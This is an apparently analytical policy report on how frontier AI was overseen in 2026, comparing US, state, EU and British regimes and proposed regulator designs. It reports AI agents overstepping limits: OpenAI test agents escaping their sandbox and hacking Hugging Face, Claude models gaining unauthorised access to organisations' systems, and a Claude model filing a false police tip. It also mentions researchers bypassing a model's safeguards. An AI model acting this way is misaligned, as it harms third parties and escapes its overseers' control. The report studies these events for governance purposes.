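On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government used a stronger power and put two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, under export controls. The controls barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had released both on 9 June, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back after 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

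The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic says that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that CAISI's researchers agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If both claims are true, the ban was largely a false alarm, but Anthropic has an obvious interest in making them. The company also trained a new filter that blocks the researchers' technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it refuses harmless requests more often.

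Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the ban arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or an agreed threshold. The Commerce Department had both the testers and the power to stop a release. If Transformer is right, having both in one department did not ensure that testing came before the ban.

As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access, staff to work alongside them and computing power for their research. This should improve the tests, but it also makes the testers more dependent on a company they are testing.

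Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the two White House offices had next asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to partners the government approved. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. This was in effect an *any-one-can-stop rule*, although no law had created it. Around 20 companies had access at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI complied but wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The government cleared a broad release in early July.

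### Licensing in all but name

Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal website Lawfare. Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues in full that the government now decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Other companies have seen what happened to Anthropic and are unlikely to treat a government request as optional. The Center for American Progress is on the American left, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached the same conclusion in June.

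The description is fair, but the system lacks what a licensing law would normally provide. Just Security, another legal website, points out that the order alone could not lawfully create a licence, and expects courts to block any attempt to require one without a statutory basis. Export controls do have that basis, so the government can stop a release, but no law defines when a model is safe enough to release. A company that gives in to an informal request also has no formal decision to challenge in court.

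The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and has not published it. In October, Conner still could not tell which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, those governments might be unable to give the kind of second opinion that foreign aviation authorities gave on the 737 MAX. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download, and was never meant for Chinese developers.

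Secrecy makes it hard to tell who is influencing whom. Conner worries that a president could hold back one company's model while clearing a rival's, perhaps a company in which his family had invested. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders could not easily find out if it had.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of several large technology companies signed another voluntary accord. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, cites a Semafor report that Mark Zuckerberg circulated the first version of the commitments. If that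 is right, he had more influence on this accord than he is known to have had on the proposed regulator through his August call to Trump.

### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only very large models reach. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and protect employees who report dangers. They must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that reporting an incident to the state does not make it public.

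The published frameworks let outsiders check what companies do. In February, *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), an article on the small AI news site Intelligibberish, quoted a lawyer from the policy group Encode who accused OpenAI of releasing a model without following its own framework. According to the lawyer, OpenAI argued that the framework was ambiguous. This is only an allegation, but nobody could have made it without a published framework.

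New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Two other laws go further, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, but the companies choose which ones. California will soon start designating and overseeing independent verifiers under SB 813.

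### The European Union and Britain

The AI Office is part of the European Commission. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate breaches, order corrections or impose fines until August 2026, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* explains. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the Office's powers as escalating, starting with a request for documents. The Commission can fine a company just for giving an incomplete or misleading answer.

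The possible fines are much larger than California's. If Larch had a worldwide turnover of €50 billion, it could be fined up to €1.5 billion. But the unit that enforces the rules has only 36 people, according to The Next Web.

National authorities oversee most products that companies build with AI, such as software for screening job applicants. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that a new law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the main rules for high-risk products but did not change the AI Office's powers over models.

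This *divided oversight* complicates complaints. Suppose another company builds a recruitment tool on Larch 4 and the tool treats an applicant unfairly. The applicant can complain to a national authority, but if the fault lies in the model, that authority may need the AI Office to get the information from Larch.

Germany may divide oversight further. It plans its own AI institute, starting with a small unit in which the federal cybersecurity agency covers "security" and the Federal Network Agency covers "safety". An agent that breaks out of a test and attacks another company is both a security and a safety problem. LawAI, a legal research institute, says the German institute's scope is still unsettled.

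Britain relies on existing regulators, such as those for data protection and finance, to apply existing law to AI in their own fields. Its AI Security Institute, part of the technology ministry, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. The institute has expertise that many regulators lack, but developers can legally refuse its tests, and it has no legal power to order changes to a model or block its release.

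### The escape of OpenAI's agents

Between May and July 2026 AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got out of their test environment and broke into other organisations' systems. One victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's own technical report, and other press accounts give this sequence:

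- Late May: an OpenAI team saw agents using the internet when they were not allowed to.
- 27 June: a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced that it had been the target of an attack. It knew that an autonomous system was responsible but not whose, according to HCAMag's *OpenAI's AI agents went rogue, hacked a tech startup during testing*.
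- 21 July: OpenAI said publicly that its models had done it, as Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, reported that day.
- Early August: 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, according to Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*.
- Late August: Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena.
- Around 1 October: California's attorney general did the same, a day after reports of a Federal Trade Commission investigation.
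- By 14 October: the EU's AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information.

OpenAI's staff noticed the problem first, but Hugging Face detected and shut down the attack on its own systems before OpenAI connected the attack to the test. Only OpenAI could stop the test in June, because nobody outside the company seems to have known about the alarm.

The federal government was reviewing GPT-5.6 at the time. A version of it later took part in the attack on Hugging Face, although an unreleased research model did most of it. It is unclear whether the reviewers knew about the alarm. They were examining what criminals and foreign spies might do with GPT-5.6 after its release, whereas this harm came from the developer's own test. A regulator whose work starts when a company prepares a release can easily miss dangers that arise earlier.

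California's law did not require OpenAI to report the incident. KQED explains that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. AEI's *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* adds that the laws in Illinois and New York would not have required a report either. The three states that had legislated all left the same gap, so the problem of shared errors applies to the laws themselves. When states copy one another's laws, compliance is easier for companies, but mistakes in the original law go uncorrected.

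European law worked better in this case. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that the incident was reportable under the AI Act, and OpenAI did tell the AI Office about it. But similar incidents in future may not be reportable. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. One likely difficulty is that a model can do harm during testing, before anyone has put it on the European market.

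OpenAI was slow to answer to those affected. On 30 September, about ten weeks after its first public statement, it said it had sent notices to 100 outside organisations. The notices covered cases where its models had got past somebody's security or disrupted a website or service, and OpenAI decided for itself which cases qualified.

Outside evaluators also reviewed the incident, but their access depended on the company. Duball cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of the three had been the contact for two of the evaluators during that review. OpenAI says the employees mishandled sensitive information. Even if OpenAI is right, the episode shows that evaluators are in a weak position without a legal right to the evidence.

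One company's disclosure also led another to find problems of its own. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests after OpenAI's announcement. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems without anyone outside Anthropic discovering it.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

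The second incident was much smaller. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam, so it probably did little harm. If it had been convincing and named a real person, detectives might have investigated that person, who would never have learned that the tip came from an AI.

Anthropic took about two months to detect the tip and report it. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune. On 9 October Anthropic published an account of the tip and other unintended actions by its models on real websites, some of which belonged to government agencies. It called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

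Anthropic itself found the problem, judged how serious it was and ordered the stop. The police had received the tip in July but presumably could not have known where it came from. California's law would not have required a report, because nobody died or was injured. The police could criticise Anthropic in public, but no American AI regulator had a duty to take up their complaint, and most people harmed by an AI model would get less attention than a police department.

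### Duplication, gaps and correction

The OpenAI case shows both duplication and a gap in oversight. Before 16 July, no public body seems to have been able to learn that agents were escaping. By mid-October, attorneys general in at least 15 states, the AI Office and reportedly the Federal Trade Commission were all interested in much the same events. So far, having more overseers has led to more investigations after the harm but no earlier warning.

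The duplication may still be useful, because the investigators can compare what OpenAI tells each of them. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which retells a Euronews report, says that the AI Office sent its requests because it considered the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient. All these bodies still depend mostly on records that the companies hold.

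Jurisdictions have, to some extent, made up for gaps in each other's oversight. European law covered an incident that the three state laws missed, and state attorneys general investigated while the federal government was agreeing on voluntary commitments with the industry. But the states and the EU have so far only asked questions, whereas foreign aviation authorities grounded the 737 MAX.

The federal government acted much faster than the EU. It restricted Fable 5 three days after its release, while the EU's questions to OpenAI became public almost three months after the company's disclosure. This does not show that one central authority handles emergencies better, because Fable 5 was a public product with a known weakness, while OpenAI's tests were secret. The quick restriction of Fable 5 may also have been the most mistaken of these decisions.

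The record is too short for firm conclusions. The AI Office has had its enforcement powers for four months, and SB 53 has been in force for eleven. There is not yet a series of fines or court rulings to compare. The known incidents are also a biased sample, because most come from companies that looked for problems and disclosed them. KQED points out that silence from other developers does not mean they have had no similar incidents.

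### One national rule or many state laws

American politicians have argued since 2025 about whether federal law should override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing them. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to propose a national law that would replace many of them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Doing so would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

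The first argument for one national rule is the cost of complying with different state rules. A developer releases the same model in every state but may face a 15-day reporting deadline in California, a 72-hour deadline in New York and a compulsory audit in Illinois. The strictest large state can also, in practice, set the rule for people in other states, who had no vote on it. Finally, the federal government has classified information about hacking and foreign threats that no state can match.

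Cost is a weaker objection to state frontier laws than to state AI laws in general. The frontier laws apply to a few very large companies that can afford lawyers, and New York has amended its law to bring it closer to California's. The many other state laws, on subjects such as hiring and chatbots, are a greater concern for small companies.

The case for the states is that a national rule protects people only if the national government enforces it fairly. The federal framework is currently voluntary and secret. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this kind of control "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law. State attorneys general, unlike the six federal bodies, are independent of the president.

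States may also be reluctant to regulate local companies strictly. California is home to OpenAI and Anthropic, and KQED reports that its legislature softened SB 53 to overcome industry resistance, after the governor had vetoed an earlier bill. State banking supervisors were similarly easier on banks when strictness might have cost local jobs. Alabama, which has no leading AI company to protect, sent OpenAI a subpoena more than a month before California did. This fits the idea that states have less to lose by acting against companies based elsewhere, but a single comparison is weak evidence, and the two offices may have had other reasons for their timing.

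The effect of a federal law would also depend on which state powers it overrode. Most of the 15 attorneys general cannot have been relying on frontier AI laws, because few states have one. If Congress replaced only those laws, the attorneys general could still investigate under general laws, such as consumer protection law. A federal law that barred states from any action against AI developers would remove the main American check on the federal government's own decisions about AI.

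## Proposed designs judged against the evidence

In June 2026 the US government held back two companies' models with export controls and informal requests, and by July companies and officials were both looking for something more predictable. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, under one national system. Nobody has settled who would run it, and five designs have attracted serious attention. The evidence so far suggests five conditions to judge them by:

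- Pay and assignment: the company neither chooses nor pays its own checker. Auditors in Gujarat became far more honest when this changed.
- No choice of overseer: a company cannot leave a strict overseer for a lenient one, as some American banks did.
- Separate information: the overseer runs its own tests. Many countries approved the 737 MAX, but their approvals depended largely on Boeing's checks.
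- A *backstop* with a duty to act: a named body must step in if the main overseer does nothing. Britain lacked a clear leader of this kind when Northern Rock got into trouble.
- One entry point for complaints: a person harmed by a model can go to a single office, which has to get the complaint decided. The A-level student of 2020 had several offices to try, and none had to consider her case.

A randomised experiment supports the condition on pay and assignment, whereas the condition on complaints rests on a few case reports.

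### A standards body funded by industry

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposes an American standards body for frontier AI in his July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He models it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by their fees.

Industry would provide most of the new body's funding, and the board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. At first, companies could voluntarily share a model for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Companies would help develop the early tests. Later, the body would write its own and keep them from the companies so that nobody could train a model to pass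 them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

The essay leaves open who would appoint the board, who would decide when testing becomes compulsory and where a company could appeal. FINRA runs an arbitration service for investors in dispute with their brokers, but Hassabis proposes nothing similar for people harmed by AI. In *A FINRA for AI?*, Kahn (2026) reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for a voluntary start but wanted independent audits and a precise timetable for ending the voluntary phase.

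The Trump administration has considered a similar plan. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop it, and the new regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees financial markets. It was unclear in July who would pay for the regulator, what it would test or how much control the SEC would have. Wall Street firms, which worry about AI-assisted hacking, would help AI companies set the standards. That might make capture harder, since another well-organised industry would want strict cybersecurity tests, but these firms have less reason to push for tests of other dangers.

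FINRA depends heavily on government. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, explains that brokers must join such a body, that its rules have the force of law, and that the SEC can add to or remove them. A broker can appeal its decisions to the SEC and then to a federal court. Ramzanali and Lenhart add that FINRA enforces securities laws Congress has built up over nearly a century. There is no comparable federal AI law for a new body to enforce.

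Even with this support, FINRA has many critics. Ramzanali and Lenhart quote the campaign group Better Markets, which found "little evidence" that FINRA polices brokers adequately. The group expects an AI version without a government agency behind it to be weaker still. Kahn reports that a former FINRA head of enforcement considers its fines so low that some large firms find them cheaper than compliance. SLCG, which advises on securities lawsuits, counted at least 13 brokerages that it thought should have received a new high-risk label in the first year FINRA could use it, but FINRA had not given the label to any of them. These criticisms suggest leniency, though they don't show that a government agency would have been stricter.

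Steele (2026), a former Treasury official writing for the Roosevelt Institute on the lessons of financial crises, accepts self-regulation as part of AI oversight but not all of it. Steele also warns against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, three specialists, two of them former chief AI officials at government agencies, ask how an industry-funded American body would stay independent of its funders and protect its test results from foreign spies. They doubt that allies would accept it as the judge of international standards. They also want it to have guaranteed access to models and enough skilled testers, and they point out that there is no settled science yet for measuring what frontier models can do.

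The proposed remedy separates three jobs. Funders outside the industry would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, the industry would pay for shared testing equipment, and evaluation would be separate from both. This protects the standards, through which Larch could most easily influence every evaluator at once. The shared equipment could still cause all the evaluators to miss the same problems.

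Thomas has the most detailed answers to the charge of capture:

- Money: a levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the body, so no AI developer could threaten to withhold its share.
- Board: independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three, and only the board could remove a member.
- Backstop: a unit in the Commerce Department, built around the government's testing centre, CAISI, could demand a rule by a deadline and write its own if the body failed to respond adequately. It could also punish companies directly.

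The weak point is how the independent members would be chosen. Each would need majority support from both the industry members and the sitting independent members. Thomas wants people whom the industry respects, but this rule would let the industry members veto anyone they expect to be strict. Thomas also argues that companies will press for enforcement because each wants its rivals scrutinised. But there are so few companies that they could just as easily agree to be lenient with one another.

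A private regulator modelled on FINRA would also face constitutional limits. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026), the law professor Kevin Frazier sees a serious argument for relying on private experts, since government has less expertise and moves slowly, but says that supporters may not fully acknowledge the constitutional barriers or the repeated failures of audited self-regulation. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) also identifies the Constitution as the problem. The main difficulty, according to Thomas, is that a private body's rules cannot bind anyone until a government agency approves them, and some courts have indicated that the agency must also be able to edit them. The law, like the evidence on backstops, therefore favours a strong public supervisor. But a president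 who controls the supervisor gains some control over the rules.

### A regulator in the Commerce Department

Three proposals in Congress, none of which is law, would create a regulator within the Commerce Department. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. Under the bill, a developer's duties depend on its size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

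The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) gives the clearest account of the July version. Developers would publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the department about critical safety incidents. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, which matters because OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test. The department would license *independent verifiers*. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California. A violation lasting 90 days could therefore cost $90 million, which is still less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion. Such a company would probably worry more about the power to suspend a model's development or deployment, which the Foundation for American Innovation describes.

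The bill grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. The July bill overrode fewer state laws, mainly new ones on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. Trahan has since revised it again. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the December version sets no binding federal safety standards and would leave stronger state laws in place.

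The other two proposals Transformer describes are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, create a power to block unsafe models, and override state laws.

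A single national regulator would stop developers from choosing their overseer and could compare incidents across companies. But the Commerce Department, which would house it, exists largely to promote business. Japan's nuclear regulator and America's offshore drilling regulator also belonged to government departments that promoted the industries they regulated. Thomas concedes that the Commerce Department leans towards industry, but replies that any federal supervisor will follow the party in power, because the president can now remove the heads of even formally independent agencies at will.

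The reply is reasonable, but it also means that putting several federal agencies in charge would add little independence. Political control has already affected CAISI's leadership. Kahn reports that its director resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its original choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic.

Staff shortages could weaken the regulator even without political interference. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews another plan that relies on CAISI, says that a pre-release testing requirement is only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up. It also suggests that with roughly five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors.

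The July FRONTIER bill included a partial backstop outside the president's control. State attorneys general could sign up to receive incident reports and enforce the penalties. None would be required to, however, and the reports would come from developers. The SAFE AI Act would give a clearer remedy to a stranger who gave Larch 4 a password, because it could make Larch liable, but the stranger might have to go to court.

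### A new expert agency

Ramzanali and Lenhart, writing in December 2026, want Congress to create a new agency with broader responsibilities. They compare American technology law to software patched too often. They argue that rules for a few frontier developers will leave many AI problems untouched, because Congress never dealt with data collection or the power of large technology companies. Their agency would enforce safety testing and transparency, encourage competition and protect data from surveillance and theft.

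A broad agency would make it easier for people to complain. Someone treated unfairly by a recruitment tool could complain without knowing whether the fault lay in the model, the data or the company that combined them. The agency could also prevent some of the gaps in responsibility that arise when each regulator covers a separate subject.

The wide remit has drawbacks. Officials responsible for competition might want smaller companies to get access to a powerful model, while those responsible for safety might want fewer people to have it. The head of a single agency could settle that disagreement without the public learning about it, whereas two agencies might have to argue in public.

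Thomas thinks a new agency would have the advantage of a clean slate, but would be the hardest option to get through Congress and could take years to set up. Britain's experience supports the warning about time, since it was still designing a single construction regulator nearly nine years after the Grenfell fire. Thomas also doubts that Congress would let civil servants earn the roughly $1 million a year he estimates good AI engineers cost. He accepts that Congress could in theory give a public agency the same freedom to hire, raise money and act quickly as a private body, but objects that it never has.

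Ramzanali and Lenhart can answer that a private body is not a quick alternative because, as FINRA shows, it also needs laws to enforce and an agency to supervise it. A temporary arrangement could fill the gap if it had an end date. Without one, companies that had adapted to the temporary body would have a reason to lobby against its replacement.

A new agency could meet most of the five conditions or very few of them, depending on the law that created it. If Congress funded the agency each year, a company could try to get the agency's budget cut. If a levy funded it, Congress would have less control over it, but voters would too. Congress would also have to decide whether the agency tested models itself or reviewed what Larch sent in.

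### Verifiers that compete for clients

In a 2023 paper on "regulatory markets", the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license several competing private regulators in each field. Every company would have to hire one, but could choose which one and could switch to another.

Dean Ball adapts the idea in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* and makes joining voluntary. It would work as follows:

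1. A government commission licenses private verifiers that have the right expertise and are independent of industry.
2. A developer chooses a verifier, which publishes its standards and audits the developer once a year.
3. A certified developer gets protection from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing its models. It loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
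4. The verifier can withdraw the protection if the developer breaks the standards.
5. The commission audits the verifiers. If it revokes a verifier's licence, every client of that verifier loses its protection.

Ball expects competition to keep costs down and encourage new methods, such as using AI to monitor AI. A developer would remain liable for harm from its own use of a model, including when a model escapes from a test.

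The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient verifier, and Ball's fifth step is meant to prevent this. Whether it works depends on how likely revocation is and how much a developer would lose as a result. Suppose a lenient verifier saves Larch $20 million a year, and there is a 2 per cent chance each year that the commission will revoke the verifier's licence. If losing the protection would cost Larch $500 million, the average loss is $10 million a year, so Larch still does better with the lenient verifier. With the other figures unchanged, Larch would prefer a strict one only if the protection were worth more than $1 billion or the chance of revocation were above 4 per cent.

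The commission might also be reluctant to revoke the licence of a verifier with several large clients, because careful developers would lose their protection along with the careless one. There are only about five frontier developers, so a verifier could hardly afford to lose one as a client.

Supporters can say that a lenient certificate is better than none, since developers now face no general federal duty to have one. Ball also suggests limiting how many staff come from the AI industry and requiring staff to sell their shares in AI companies. These measures would reduce personal conflicts of interest, but the verifier would still need clients.

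The July FRONTIER bill combined private verifiers with a public regulator. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes verifiers, welcomed the bill in a statement on Capitol Releases, praising "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for real-world results. If developers choose their verifiers, the verifiers would have an incentive to be lenient even with a Commerce Department licence. The department could remove that incentive by assigning verifiers to developers and paying the verifiers from a common fund, as the researchers did with auditors in Gujarat. Verifiers could then compete for a share of the work by being accurate.

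### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) called independent monitors inside companies one of the most promising ideas and wanted a law requiring them at every company.

Rosenbacke and colleagues support the evaluators' access but think it is only a start. Anthropic compared the idea to bank supervision, but they reply that a bank supervisor has three things these evaluators lack: pay that the bank does not control, a process known in advance for turning a question into an order, and the power to stop the bank from doing something.

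In their version, a common fund would pay the evaluators. A concern would go to a named senior person at the company, then its board, then an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. Someone the chief executive could not dismiss would have the power to stop very large training runs, releases of very capable models, and the use of AI agents outside a closed test environment. This power would cover OpenAI's July incident, which a check before release would have missed.

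Each important decision would also have a named owner, which helps with the problem of many hands because one person has to answer for the decision. Before acting, the company would record the evidence, who had objected, and who made the decision. The public would see a summary, but only the supervisor would see the objectors' names, so that junior staff could object safely. After an accident, reviewers would judge whether the decision was reasonable given what the owner knew at the time. Without that rule, owners might choose whatever was easiest to defend.

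The company would publish how long each model took to build and how long outsiders took to check it. If Larch 4 took 200 days to build and 60 to check, while Larch 5 took 100 to build and 90 to check, the checkers would be falling behind. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat this comparison as a warning sign rather than a measure of safety, since a long review can still be poor.

Companies could publish these records and figures immediately. The power to stop companies would need a contract, and Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a company facing a costly stop could withdraw from it. The stops would take effect only when enough companies had signed, so that the first to sign would not be penalised. Rosenbacke and colleagues see the contract as a way to gain experience until a law replaces it, much as New York's banks examined one another before the United States had a central bank.

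The proposed independent body has a confusing role. It would receive the most serious concerns, and only it could extend an emergency stop. Yet under the outline for setting it up, it would not be a regulator or evaluate models, and would only judge companies' answers about who is in control. It might therefore be unable to tell whether the evaluators or Larch were right about Larch 4. The outline also limits each contributor to 20 per cent of the budget, so the body would need at least five contributors, and the four largest developers could not fund it alone.

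Evaluators who work in a company's building for years may come to share its outlook. A regulator with strong powers may also not use them. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the Swiss supervisor of Credit Suisse, which had worried about the bank for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Three of the four researchers disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions and so have an interest in companies keeping records of decisions.

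### The five designs side by side

The table applies the five conditions to each design. "Unspecified" means that whether the design meets the condition depends on details that are still undecided.

| Condition | FINRA-style body (Hassabis) | Commerce regulator (three bills) | New expert agency | Competing verifiers (Ball) | Evaluators with a stop (Rosenbacke and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
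| Pay and assignment outside the company's control | Unspecified: industry pays, but it is unclear how or who appoints the board | Met for SAFE AI's government evaluators; unspecified for FRONTIER's private verifiers | Unspecified: depends on its funding law | Unmet: the developer hires its verifier | Met: a common fund pays, and the company cannot dismiss the person who holds the stop |
| No choice of overseer | Unmet: companies can decline at first, and there is no date for a change | Met: all covered developers answer to one department | Met: the law would bind all covered companies | Unmet: choice is the purpose of the design | Unmet: companies can refuse the contract or withdraw |
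| Separate information | Met: it tests models itself, though companies help to design the early tests | Met: the bills set up evaluations, if CAISI has enough staff | Unspecified: it could run tests or only review the company's | Unspecified: each verifier chooses its methods | Met: evaluators have the same access as employees |
| Backstop with a duty to act | Unspecified: there is federal oversight, but no stated duty to step in | Unmet: state attorneys general could enforce FRONTIER but would not have to | Unspecified: depends on which powers other agencies keep | Unmet: the commission can revoke licences but cannot stop a model | Unspecified: an independent body can extend a stop, but its duty is unclear |
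| One entry point for complaints | Unspecified: the plan covers testing only | Unspecified: the incident reports come from developers | Unspecified: its broad remit would make this easier | Unmet: victims of misuse also lose some rights to sue | Unspecified: the public gets summaries, but no complaints office |

Thomas's version of the FINRA-style body would do better than Hassabis's because it would make membership compulsory and let the supervisor act when the body did not. None of the designs clearly gives people a single place to complain, probably because the designers were thinking mainly about disasters rather than individuals' problems.

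Some conditions in the table matter more than others, so counting how many each design meets would be misleading. A regulator that runs its own tests but cannot stop a model is little use in an emergency, and a complaints office can do nothing about a catastrophe that has already happened. The table also doesn't show who controls the overseer. Commerce meets several conditions, but a president who wanted Larch 4 released could put pressure on everyone involved.

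### A disagreement two weeks before release

Suppose a tester finds, 14 days before the release of Larch 4, that the model can break into a hospital's computers if given three days. Larch, the developer, replies that the test gave the model unrealistic help. Both sides may be sincere. Much depends on whether the release goes ahead if the dispute is still unsettled on the release date.

In the voluntary phase of Hassabis's plan, the standards body could warn Larch and the government, but Larch could still release the model on schedule. The Commerce Department might use export controls, as it did in June. Once the tests became compulsory, Larch could not release the model in the United States until it passed. Thomas adds a process for resolving the dispute, in which staff would first try to agree on a fix with Larch. If that failed, Larch could have a formal hearing and then appeal to the board,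 the supervisor and a court. The process would almost certainly take longer than two weeks, but the model would stay off the market in the meantime.

Under the July FRONTIER bill, officials would have to act to suspend Larch 4, so an overloaded office could let the model out by doing nothing. The MONITOR Act would instead bar Larch from releasing the model without approval, so delay would protect the public from a dangerous model but also keep a safe one from people who need it. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government's own evaluators might have seen the problem while Larch was still developing the model, when it would have been cheaper to fix. Under all three proposals, a minister could overrule the testers.

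A new agency could follow either approach. Congress might copy the drug-review rule that restarted the clock when an application was incomplete. That rule helped Frances Kelsey keep thalidomide off the American market. Larch would then have to answer the question about hospitals before the agency's deadline started to run again. The rule would need a limit, or officials could keep asking questions to avoid a decision.

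Under Ball's plan, the verifier could refuse to certify Larch, but it could not stop the release. Larch could release the model without a certificate and accept the risk of lawsuits, or look for another verifier. The commission could make switching harder by requiring the old verifier to send its findings to the new one. If Larch ignored the warning and criminals then used Larch 4 to attack a hospital, a court might find that Larch had been reckless, in which case even a certificate from the second verifier would not protect it. That risk might deter Larch, but if it did not, the court could act only after the attack.

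The outcome for evaluators inside Larch depends on whether a contract is in force. With access alone, they could object and perhaps publish, but Larch would decide. Adding the records that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would let the public later learn which executive had overruled the warning. Under the contract, the evaluators would take the dispute to a senior manager, then the board, then the independent body. If each had four days to respond, this would take 12 of the 14 days. The person with the power to stop the release could then do so on day 13, unless Larch had withdrawn from the contract on day 12.
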